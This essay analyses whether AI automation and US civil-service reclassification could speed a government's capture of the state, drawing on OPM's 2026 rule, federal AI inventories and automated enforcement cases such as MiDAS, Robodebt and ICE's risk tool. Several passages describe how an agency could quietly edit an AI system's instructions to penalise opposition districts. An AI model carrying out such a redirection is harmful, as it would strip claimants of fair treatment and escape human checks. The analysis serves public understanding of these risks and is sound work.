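Large staff cuts began more than a year before the first conversions. Soon after Trump took office, the government dismissed about 25,000 probationary workers, who had not yet served long enough to earn full protection. In September 2025 a federal court in California found that OPM's directive behind these dismissals was unlawful and usurped other agencies' authority (U.S. District Court, 2025). The court had earlier ordered six agencies to take workers back, but the Supreme Court suspended that order. Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of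 Luck'* reported that the government has since appealed, arguing that the workers are "simply out of luck".

The total fall was much larger. Government Executive reported that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, a period that includes Biden's last months. It also reported that the diplomatic workforce had shrunk by about a quarter under Trump by December 2026. OPM's own figures have become harder to check because that December it took federal workforce data off its website while it reviewed whether two public dashboards had revealed more than it intended.

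These cuts show that a government can lose many employees quickly while most of those who remain keep their legal protection. They are not in themselves evidence of capture, since a government may want a smaller state for ordinary political reasons. They are also a crude way to gain control, because dismissing people for being new removes supporters and opponents alike, whereas reclassification lets a government single out individuals in senior posts.

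### A check or an obstruction?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) bases its case for reclassification on how much a president has to delegate. Its final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), argues that career officials exercise powers under hundreds of thousands of separate statutory provisions, and that a president can hardly ensure that they all follow his priorities. In OPM's view, when these unelected officials resist, they block a programme that voters chose. OPM wants to give them a stronger incentive to carry it out. The June order directs agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for converted staff, which adds a reward to the threat of dismissal.

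The White House also cites surveys in which only about two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter for seriously poor performance. If those answers are accurate, the ordinary removal procedures need repair. But the surveys covered misconduct and poor work, not political resistance, which researchers found to be uncommon under both Reagan and Trump.

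Defenders of a "unitary executive" make a constitutional argument that doesn't depend on whether officials obstruct anyone. They believe the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct, and if necessary dismiss, everyone who uses it. In its rule, OPM argues more narrowly that Congress has little power to shield "officers", who hold significant authority of their own, and that the current protections cover some of them. This argument applies better to a senior official who decides policy than to a procurement manager, who may well be an ordinary employee.

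Critics reply that officials who can lose their jobs at any time will learn to put the president's wishes before the law. The American Federation of Government Employees objected that the order removes protection against political retaliation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers 'at-will' employees* (2026). Bednar and others fear a return to the nineteenth-century spoils system, in which parties gave government jobs to their supporters. The White House answers that agencies will still fill these jobs on merit, regardless of a candidate's politics. Merit hiring limits whom a government can hire, but it does little to protect a qualified official whom the government wants to remove.

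History partly supports OPM. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which ended much of the spoils system, required merit in hiring but mostly left officials easy to dismiss. Veterans gained a right to appeal outside their agency in 1944, and other employees gained full outside review only in the 1970s. A merit-based civil service can therefore exist without the present system of appeals. But a 1912 law had already required agencies to have cause for a dismissal and to give their reasons in writing. According to an official account that OPM itself quotes, the law was meant to prevent dismissals on secret charges and stop political pressure for dismissals. Reclassification removes this protection as well as the later appeal rights.

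OPM received 40,500 comments on its proposed rule, and 94% opposed it. The comments are weaker evidence of public opinion than critics suggest, because people who write to an agency are not a random sample and a single comment could count for thousands of people. For example, one person claimed to speak for 3,200.

Suppose a senior official at a grants agency receives an order to stop paying charities for which Congress has set aside money. She thinks the order is illegal, tells her superior so in writing, and delays carrying it out for three weeks while she asks for a legal opinion.

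If the order is lawful, OPM has a fair complaint, because an unelected official has held up an elected government for three weeks. If it is unlawful, she has protected the charities sooner than a court could, and some might have closed before a judge heard their case. But she has to act before anyone knows which it is, so it matters a lot who judges her decision afterwards. If she had ordinary protection, the agency could still try to dismiss her, but it would have to state a reason and perhaps defend it before the Merit Systems Protection Board. Once her post is in Schedule Policy/Career, the agency could dismiss her the day she objects. Any complaint of retaliation would go to the agency's general counsel, who might be the lawyer who approved the order.

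OPM could reply that the charities can still sue, and that judges, not officials, should decide what is lawful. That is a good answer when the people affected know what has happened and a court can put it right, but a poor one for something like Nixon's request that the tax authority investigate his opponents, because the targets would probably not have learned about it in time.

The official in this example objected openly. An official who disliked the order for political reasons might work slowly and blame the computer system. Reclassification threatens both, but the open objector is much easier to find, so reclassification may discourage honest objections more than the hidden obstruction that OPM complains about. A narrower rule could have made it quicker to dismiss officials who stall lawful orders, while keeping an outside appeal for anyone dismissed after objecting that an order was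 illegal.

Bednar suggested watching for immediate and unexplained dismissals as a sign that the critics were right. A lack of such dismissals would be weaker evidence that the critics were wrong, because officials who know they can be dismissed may comply without anyone being dismissed.

### How reclassification and AI fit together

AI and reclassification are partly substitutes as ways for a government to control routine decisions. A government that has automated benefit claims does not need the power to dismiss the clerks who used to decide them, and it has less need to automate the claims if it can control the clerks by threatening to dismiss them.

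The people in the posts on the June list mostly manage claims processors or handle contracts, budgets and legal advice. Hardly any process claims themselves. Before an agency can put AI in charge of anything, someone has to buy the system, a lawyer may have to approve its use, and a manager has to accept its decisions. Someone may later have to approve a change to its instructions. If these people can lose their jobs for objecting, a leader could install the system faster and redirect it with less resistance.

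In the earlier example, fifty officials had to know about an improper order, and giving AI the work of 45 of them cut the chance of a leak from about 64% to about 10%. The remaining five would probably be senior people, much like those on the June list. If fear of dismissal halved each one's chance of leaking, from 2% to 1%, the overall chance would fall to about 5%. Reclassification alone, with all fifty people still in place and equally afraid, would leave it at about 39%. In this example, AI reduces the chance of a leak more than reclassification does, and using both reduces it the most.

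Staff cuts could strengthen the effect by giving agencies a practical reason to automate. An office that has lost a third of its staff but must still answer the public will find AI attractive, whatever its leaders think about political control.

Neither the June order nor OPM's memo on carrying it out mentions AI or automation. Government Executive reported that the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing and property, produced a guide at about the same time to help agencies cut, streamline and automate work. The guide connects automation with reducing what agencies do, but not with officials' job protection, so the evidence doesn't show a plan to combine the two policies. A later president could still use both, whatever the reasons for them.

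## How much government work AI does, and how long it takes to install

The second premise of the argument for rapid capture is that AI can do the staff's work. How much this weakens the checks on a leader depends on which decisions the remaining officials make.

### Who makes the decision

Suppose an agency handles disability benefit claims. In the most cautious arrangement, AI summarises each file and an official decides. The agency could also let AI decide and have an official sign each decision, or let AI decide and send out the payment or refusal without an official checking it.

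Only AI that decides and acts alone removes the human check completely. An official who has to sign can still refuse, ask for a reason or call a journalist. But this check is weak if the official has no time to read the file, and one who signs 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That official would probably notice if every claim from an opposition district failed, but might not notice a few extra refusals each week, because each would look normal on its own. Even an official who makes every decision could make a wrong one if the AI's summary left out an important medical report.

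*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* proposes a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without replacing them. The article's main criticism of statistical tools is that they mishandle unusual cases and obscure who is responsible. The model would also keep in place people who could refuse an improper order.

Staff cuts make such a model harder to maintain. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, who said the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. He would let AI agents do the work and report back, while limiting their privileges to the minimum and monitoring them continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans involved. Rojas's safeguards might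 catch an agent that entered systems without permission, but probably not one that applied an unfair rule to the files it was supposed to handle.

### What American agencies use AI for

American agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI. The combined inventory for 2025, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them.

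Fewer than that were in full operation. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of the official file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses not yet deployed and 314 retired ones, which together fall 338 short of the total. The official count of deployed and piloted uses is higher than the reconstruction's by the same number, so it apparently includes those 338 entries, whose stage is unclear. Between 29% and 38% of the listed uses were fully deployed, depending on how many of the unclear entries are running.

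Only 56 entries concern benefits processing, while 758 concern science. But an entry can be a tool for ten researchers or a system used on every claim, so the inventory can't show what share of the government's work AI does. It also has large gaps, since it leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list each use of common commercial products. The inventory also does not cover AI that DOGE deployed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

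The 445 entries that agencies classed as "high-impact" are the most relevant to capture. They generally got that label because AI output is the main basis for a significant decision. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that 215 of them belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals as well as paying benefits. A high-impact system may still need an official's signature. Agencies are supposed to describe how they test and monitor these systems and how people can appeal, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some of the required risk-management information. As a result, the public often can't tell how well an official could overrule these systems.

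The inventory also does not show whether AI replaced staff. The government has lost many employees, but Schneier and Sanders wrote in September 2025 (*AI in Government*, Schneier on Security) that DOGE had produced few successful examples of automation. Most of the early cuts seem to have left the work to fewer people, or left it undone.

The General Services Administration (GSA) wants to save a million hours of work a year, mainly by automating what its deputy head, Michael Lynch, called "repetitive, manual workflows" in Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). At roughly 2,000 hours per full-time employee, that is the work of about 500 people.

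By June 2026, Lynch put the savings from automation at 400,000 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). He linked this to a rise in the share of staff who regularly use AI, from about 15% to 70%, so his figure may be more of an estimate than a measurement. Another 500,000 hours were saved because employees pointed out tasks the GSA could drop or simplify, which doesn't necessarily require AI. Employees who use AI for their own tasks can presumably reject its output.

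GSA made its deepest staff cuts before the automation, so the automation didn't cause them. When it announced its automation plan in April 2026, it had already lost nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. By August, current and former officials were saying that its buildings service needed significant hiring to recover (Heckman 2026, *GSA looks to 'meaningfully increase' hiring to replenish its workforce*). In November, its procurement arm was aiming to hire 1,000 people (Robles 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). Some of those hires may be for new work, since GSA is taking on more of the government's purchasing, but an agency that AI had made self-sufficient would hardly need so many.

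AI already does some narrow government tasks on its own. Konkel (2026), in *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reported that nearly 200 AI bots were "running autonomously" at the agency, which supplies the American armed forces. According to an earlier ExecutiveGov article, 86 of the 109 bots counted since 2018 needed no human intervention. One bot handled billing for more than 53,000 devices, and the division's chief said it gave her specialists more time for customers and other billing problems. The bots there took over tasks rather than whole jobs, and the agency took about eight years to reach the present number.

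### The Emirates and Albania

According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI to take over half of UAE public sector* describes systems that would run workflows without human intervention.

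Much of the visible work in 2026 was preparation. In May the cabinet defined a governance framework for the programme, according to the Dubai Media Office. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop to launch the programme's strategy and policy work. The cabinet later approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). On 27 November The National reported that 17 partners had joined the government's AI ecosystem (*Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join*, 2026).

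It is unclear who could overrule an agent that refused somebody a permit. A senior official summed up the UAE's approach as "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026), but that is hard to reconcile with agents making decisions autonomously. The government seems to be keeping its staff for now, since it plans to train more than 80,000 employees to use agents, according to Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

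The Emirates are a useful test of how long installation takes. The cabinet has plenty of money and no opposition party to outvote, yet it gave itself two years to convert half of the government, and it spent at least six months of that largely on rules, training and a platform. The Emirates can't be used to judge whether AI speeds up capture, because hereditary rulers already control the government.

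Albania's virtual minister, Diella, appears to do much less, though it sounds even more radical. Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it to his cabinet in 2025 to tackle corruption. According to the Independent Media Institute, it runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told Deutsche Welle that it was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system", and that the public did not know what data it used or who maintained it. If that is still right, Diella replaced nobody, and Rama can presumably overrule it whenever he likes.

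### Why capable AI still takes years to install

These programmes lag far behind what AI can do. As of late 2026, the strongest AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while a routine benefit claim may take an official less than an hour. Yet a State Department official told Will in October that the department's chatbot saved people an average of about two hours a week.

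One reason is that a software task usually comes with all the files it needs and a way to test the result. A benefit claim may depend on a medical record in one database, an earnings history in another and a scanned letter. At the Defense Logistics Agency, staff had to look in several systems to find out what was in every warehouse. The agency has been moving this data into a single cloud environment, partly so that AI agents can search it.

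Some of what office staff know isn't in any database. An experienced claims officer may know that one hospital always enters the wrong date, or that a certain kind of gap in someone's earnings usually means they were in prison. An AI system could learn such things, but only after someone realises they matter and writes them down.

Agencies must also follow rules that Congress and OMB wrote for technology that changed more slowly. Most of these rules delay installing a system far more than they delay changing its instructions later. The table lists the delays that Brookings describes, with a rough judgement of how each would affect such a change.

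| Obstacle | Installing a system | Redirecting it later |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Planning starts 18 months before the financial year | Hardly matters, as the agency already pays for the system |
| Purchasing | The agency has to choose a supplier and agree a contract | Matters only if the supplier has to make the change |
| Security approval | A review before launch | A major change usually needs another review, but new instructions may not count as major |
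| Asking the public for new information | Six to nine months for approval | Matters only if the new policy needs new information |
| Old software and separate databases | Someone has to connect them | Does not matter |
| Unwritten knowledge | Staff have to explain how they work | Matters little for a crude rule |

An agency that asks for money in the spring of 2027 would get it in October 2028. It would then have to buy, connect and test the system, so the system might not be deciding claims before 2030, about three years after the request. Redirecting the installed system could take an afternoon if the agency's own staff can edit the system prompt.

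An improper change may even be easier to make than a good one. The agency would have to understand rare illnesses and test the results to make the system fairer to people who have them, but it would need little more than a list of postcodes to make the system lose claims from opposition districts.

Shared platforms could make installation much faster. According to Nextgov/FCW, more than 25 American agencies were using GSA's testing platform, USAi, in June 2026, and another 16 were due to join by the end of the year. GSA also negotiates prices with AI companies for the whole government. The first agency to use such a platform still has to wait for contracts and security reviews, but later ones can reuse much of that work. If the agencies' AI systems also shared instructions, one edit could affect all of them.

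### Moving the years to an earlier government

If AI does shorten state capture, much of the time it saves may have been spent earlier, on automating the government. Suppose a government begins to automate its benefits agency in 2027 because claimants are waiting eight months for an answer. The project runs late, but by 2032 software decides all the routine claims, and the agency has not replaced the officials who retired. A different party wins the 2033 election, and within a week it changes the software's instructions to favour the regions that support it.

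The new government captured the agency within a week of the election, which is also the starting point used for Hungary and Poland. Capture took six years if counted from the start of automation, but for most of that time nobody was trying to capture the agency, and the party that lost in 2033 may have valued automation for shortening queues.

Slow capture gives people time to object, as protesters did in Poland in 2017. Nobody would protest a procurement notice for claims software, nor should they, since the software may be a real improvement. But by the time the danger was obvious, it would be too late to keep some human decision-makers in place.

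AI would not move all of the years in this way, since automating a benefits agency does not shorten judges' terms. The party in the example still had to win an election and get access to the controls, but it did not have to find hundreds of officials who would apply an unfair rule and keep quiet about it.

The earlier government could have limited its successor's power by keeping officials to decide appeals, or by publishing the instructions so that any change was visible. It might not have done either because it trusted itself and had a backlog to clear.

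### Could AI protect the bureaucracy instead?

Some people worry about the opposite, that automation will make it harder for elected leaders to change what the government does. The title of a Washington Examiner article describes AI as making the "swamp" (Trump's name for the federal establishment) "unfireable".

A new minister may find automated systems hard to change. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies said how they had been developed. If only the contractor understands a system, the minister may have to pay for every change and wait for it. The minister may also struggle to find out what the system does. Brookings points out that administrators can trace an odd result from an ordinary database step by step, but may be unable to reconstruct why an AI system suggested refusing a benefit. And if the staff who used to do the work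 have gone, the minister can't simply switch the system off.

Policy can also be written into the government's contracts with companies. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a programme in Medicare, the American health insurance scheme mainly for older people, that pays companies to use AI to reject requests for "wasteful" treatment quickly. They note that AI could equally speed up the approval of necessary treatment. But a new instruction might not be enough to bring about that change, because as long as the companies earned more by refusing requests, the government would also have to change what it paid them for.

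Some contracts tie a government down less. GSA's agreement with OpenAI for ChatGPT runs through 2028 and charges for actual use, so agencies that use little will pay little (Will 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The company will also soon want a renewal, which gives it more reason to please each new government than a career official with legal protection has.

Automation may therefore hinder a leader who wants to carry out a complicated reform much more than one who wants to abuse the system. Reform requires understanding how the software treats thousands of different cases, while abuse may need only one crude rule and someone able to enter it. If that person works for the supplier, they can act as a real check by refusing, but supplier staff do not have the legal duties or protections of career officials.

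Opacity could also help a captor who has lost power. Fidesz left behind judges and regulators with long terms, but Hungary's new government knew who they were. A biased rule inside a claims system could operate for years before anyone found it.

### A slow start and a sudden rush

Even if installation takes years, there may be less time to prepare than it seems. Rose Hadshar fears that an institution unused to vetting AI will suddenly rush, and she told 80,000 Hours that she would be more comfortable with a "medium pace the whole time". She thinks careful deployment matters most, and speed makes care harder. Even a patient buyer might have trouble if one supplier were far ahead of the rest, because only that supplier's AI would be good enough to check its own systems.

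Her argument concerns armed forces, but parts of the American civil administration look much as she describes. The 2025 inventory listed almost 1,500 uses of AI waiting for deployment, and most of the high-impact systems already running lacked some of the required safety information. Agencies already have most of the shared contracts and platforms they would need to rush AI into use. An agency could have a reason to rush if a recession doubled the number of benefit claims just after it had lost a third of its staff.

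Automating at a steady pace would help only if agencies learned from it. An agency that automated one type of claim each year could compare the results with its officials' decisions and keep enough experienced people to notice problems. If it automated everything during an emergency, it might have no recent human decisions to compare with, and it would be harder to distinguish a later government's change to the rules from the system's ordinary mistakes.

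## Automated enforcement

Control of enforcement is especially useful to someone trying to capture a state, because penalties hurt opponents directly. Agencies began automating enforcement years before today's AI. Enforcing a rule takes four steps: detecting a breach, choosing whether to pursue it, deciding the penalty and carrying it out.

Suppose a woman draws unemployment benefit while she has a job. A computer can detect this by comparing her claim with the wages her employer reported. The agency then has to decide whether to pursue her case or someone else's, work out whether she lied or misunderstood the form, and get the money back.

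| Link | What software does now | Where it still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Compares records, such as benefit claims and wage reports | When the evidence isn't in a database, as with cash wages |
| Choosing whom to pursue | Flags or scores cases | To set the criteria and look into cases that don't fit them |
| Deciding the penalty | Calculates debts and fines, or recommends a decision | When the law requires a human finding, as for unemployment fraud in the United States |
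| Carrying it out | Stops payments, takes tax refunds, sends demands | For arrests, evictions and seizing goods |

The best-documented cases are from Michigan, Australia and the US immigration service, and the software in all three mostly followed simple fixed rules. Current AI could also read a person's letter of explanation and weigh it against their employer's records, so an agency could now automate more of each case than these three did.

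### Database entries and physical force

Software can do more of the last step for some penalties than for others. Stopping a benefit, issuing a fine or revoking a licence takes an entry in a database, and nobody has to visit the person for it to take effect. Freezing an account works the same way, although a private bank may have to make the entry. Office systems can fully automate these penalties.

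Software alone can't carry out an arrest or an eviction, because somebody has to go to the person and use force or threaten to. Whoever is sent can refuse, or tell a journalist who the target was. Robots might eventually remove this limit. The Forethought report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it adds that robots need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

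The need for physical force protects people less than it seems to, because a database entry can lead to force later. In *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*, federal judge David Lawson recounts Patti Jo Cahoo's claim that she did not learn Michigan's software had found her guilty of fraud until the state refused her new benefits in 2015. She was later evicted from her home. Whoever evicts a tenant like her sees an ordinary case of unpaid rent and has no reason to refuse. Similarly, a police officer may arrest a driver because a database lists the licence as revoked, without knowing who revoked it or why.

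### How limited staff restrains selective enforcement

Laws usually cover far more conduct than officials have time to pursue. Suppose a tax authority has 1,000 auditors who can each complete 20 audits a year, and two million taxpayers have made mistakes on their returns. The authority can audit only 1% of them. If a president wanted it to audit 10,000 donors to a rival party, half its auditors would have to spend the year on them. The authority would collect less from everyone else, and those 500 auditors might notice that they were auditing the rival party's donors.

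If software could do the audits for almost nothing, the authority could pursue the donors without neglecting anyone else. It would need no new law, because it already has the power to audit them. Some of the donors would have made real mistakes, so each penalty could be lawful on its own.

Selective enforcement of this kind is hard to challenge in court. Donors who did make a mistake can't deny it, so they have to show that the authority let off others who made the same mistake, and the authority holds that evidence. In their Lawfare agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI means the law on selective and vindictive prosecution must be fundamentally rethought.

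Cheap enforcement could also let an authority audit everyone, so it would not need to single people out. But a leader who penalised two million people in one year would probably lose their votes. Detecting every mistake and pursuing only some of them would be safer for the leader.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired a company in August 2011 to build new software, called MiDAS, and began using it in October 2013. For the next 22 months, MiDAS handled all four links of most fraud cases with little or no human review.

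Lawson's account of how MiDAS worked relies on claims that Cahoo and four other people made in their lawsuit. MiDAS took the wages an employer had reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over its weeks. Somebody who worked in January and truthfully claimed benefits in March therefore seemed to be hiding income. The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, sometimes to an online account that the person no longer used. Anyone who chose the wrong answer or didn't reply within ten days automatically received a finding of fraud.

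The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. People had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take their wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency didn't need a court order to take wages. The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average.

Most of the fraud findings were wrong. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases that nobody had appealed, and the state reversed 85% of those findings. The computer had passed another 22,589 cases to investigators, and the state reversed 44% of those. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The investigators seem to have avoided many of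 the computer's mistakes, although they may have received different kinds of cases. They were still wrong almost half the time, so a human check on automated findings can be quite weak.

Few people at the agency could have slowed the system down. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, the year before the system started. The software may not have been the reason, since CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) linked such layoffs to reduced federal funding. Many of the remaining staff handled only one step of the process. Lawson's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes a collections chief who had no part in deciding who had committed fraud and no power to stop the collections. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

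Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice went "unheeded". He later drafted the agency's defence of automated findings, which makes him an imperfect example of a dissenter, but his position shows how automation weakens an objection. An official who has to process each case can delay it, but MiDAS could run without Geskey doing anything. The plaintiffs also alleged that officials took some judges off fraud appeals after they raised concerns.

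However, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. The employees' complaints worked because the director was willing to act on them, and an official appointed by someone capturing the state might not be.

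The courts took much longer. More than a year after the automatic findings were switched off, the Associated Press (2017) reported that the governor had signed a law against finding fraud without human verification, and that the two sides in a federal lawsuit had just agreed on a proposed injunction. A second lawsuit sought money for the victims, and Michigan's Supreme Court ruled only in 2022 that they could claim it (Michigan Public, 2022). A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, almost eight and a half years after the switch-off. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the settlement covered about 3,000 people and that about 40,000 had been wrongly accused.

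Moffet-Massey and Geskey paid no damages to Cahoo and the others. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that both were immune because no earlier ruling had clearly established that their notices and appeal procedure were unlawful. This kind of immunity favours whoever automates a penalty first, since courts won't yet have ruled on anything similar.

### Australia's Robodebt

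Australia's Robodebt scheme used almost the same shortcut. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly figures. The Department of Human Services divided the yearly figure by 26, and if the result didn't match the reported income, the system automatically raised a debt, as Information Age explains. A student who earned A$13,000 in one summer and then went on benefits would seem to have hidden A$500 every fortnight. Checking payslips would have taken a large staff, but averaging needed only data the government already had.

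The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week before Christmas 2016. In total, 526,000 people received one. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

The Robodebt scheme continued for years despite objections. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses earlier ministers of ignoring or dismissing repeated concerns from public servants, victims and legal experts. That statement comes from a political opponent of those ministers, but tribunal decisions support the charge that they were warned. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,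 requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision settled one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep applying the formula to everyone else.

Some recipients then went to the Federal Court, which found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, more than four years after it began. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, according to a summary by APRA (2024), the country's financial regulator. The prime minister apologised in June 2020.

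### The immigration agency's risk tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed a system its officers already used, whereas Michigan and Australia installed new ones. Since about 2013, a risk-assessment tool had advised ICE officers whether the people they arrested should be detained or released while immigration courts considered their cases. It could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. According to the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit, ICE removed the bond option in 2015. In June 2017 it removed the release option, which an ICE spokesman confirmed to Vice.

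ICE also changed how the tool scored risk. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020), lawyers for the detainees, explained in a court filing, *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce*, that a total of 10 points put a person in the "high risk" category. Before the change, only people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 received 14 points for how they had entered. Afterwards, everyone who had entered without inspection or on an unknown date seems to have received them.

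Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change of 5 June 2017 and found that the share of people released fell immediately from around 10% to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers almost never overrode that advice. Before the change, they had overridden its recommendations to release people more than half the time, so they had not simply been following the tool. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release somebody. Officers and supervisors were therefore a weak check on a change that increased detention.

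In New York the fall was much steeper. In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2020) cites figures that Hausman prepared for the plaintiffs. Among people the tool rated as low risk, 47% got release or bond between January 2013 and the change to the tool, but under 4% did from then until September 2019. The change probably can't explain all of this, and the plaintiffs alleged that the New York office had also adopted a blanket policy of detaining people. ICE denied this and pointed out that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. That might explain a low overall release rate, but it hardly explains such a steep fall among people rated as low risk.

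The redirection took less than four months. On 17 February 2017 the secretary of homeland security issued guidance on President Trump's orders for stricter enforcement, and in June ICE emailed its field offices that the tool's recommendations would now comply with those orders. Michigan had needed 26 months to install its system. ICE needed no new staff, and it already had officers to make arrests and jails to hold people. Keeping somebody in custody takes no further use of force, so the tool could affect thousands of detentions.

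Outsiders took much longer to discover the change and respond. In 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union uncovered the fall in releases through a freedom of information request, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The tool's full method became public only when Evans and Koulish published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). The lawsuit began on 28 February 2020, and about a month later Hellerstein ordered the New York office to return to its earlier practice. By then the change was almost three years old.

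The order achieved little. In November 2020 an ICE official testified that the office was still using the altered tool and had only added a worksheet for recording its reasons. A settlement in March 2022 required ICE to consider each person for release, but in 2025 Hellerstein found that the office was violating it. Newsday reported that the office had released only 0.8% of people since the settlement and set bond for 0.4%. Most of those years fell under President Biden, so the low release rate outlasted the administration that had changed the tool. It isn't clear from these figures whether the tool or the office's habits kept the rate low.

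### Were these cases capture?

None of these cases is state capture as defined here. Michigan and Australia made errors. Michigan wanted to reduce fraud and raise revenue, Australia wanted to recover overpayments, and there is no evidence that either used its system to punish opponents. ICE carried out the policy of an elected president. Its change may have been unlawful, but presidents are entitled to make immigration enforcement stricter within the law.

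The objection is right about motive, but MiDAS would have taken people's tax refunds just as fast under a rule aimed at opposition districts. The three cases are therefore evidence of how quickly an automated penalty can reach tens of thousands of people and how little the remaining staff may do to prevent it, but not of any government using such a penalty to capture a state.

A captor's system might be easier or harder to expose than these were. Robodebt produced half a million possible complainants. If a government penalised only 500 critics, far fewer people would complain, and each penalty could pass for an ordinary mistake. But critics such as journalists and party donors are more likely than unemployed people to have lawyers, and might soon discover that colleagues had received the same letter.

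Motive probably also affects how long a system stays in use after a court rules against it. The Australian government gave up income averaging after losing in the Federal Court, perhaps because it had little to gain from defending a formula known to be wrong. ICE wanted more people in detention, and five years after the first injunction its New York office was still releasing almost nobody. A captor would also want the software's results, so ICE is probably the better guide to how a captured agency would respond to a court order.

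## Who can redirect an automated office, and whether it would refuse

ICE redirected its risk tool by changing how the tool scored people. An office that runs on a modern AI model has more settings, and different organisations control them. The argument for rapid capture assumes that the AI will obey whoever controls it, and that this person can redirect it everywhere at once. Whether either assumption holds depends on which settings a leader can change.

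### Four layers of control

Suppose a tax authority uses a commercial AI model to choose which returns to audit. The developer's training gives the model its general habits, including what it tends to refuse. The developer also writes usage rules, which the authority accepts in its contract. The authority's technical staff write a system prompt and set the model's permissions, such as which databases it can open and whether it can send letters. An official then types a request.

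| Layer | Who holds it | Time needed to change it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Weeks or months for a new model, less for light retraining | The developer's staff, and anyone who tests the new version |
| Usage rules | The developer and the agency, by contract | As long as the negotiation takes | Lawyers and managers on both sides |
| System prompt and permissions | The agency, or a contractor that runs the system | Minutes | Staff who can see the settings or the logs |
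| Individual instruction | Any official with access | Seconds | Anyone who reads the logs |

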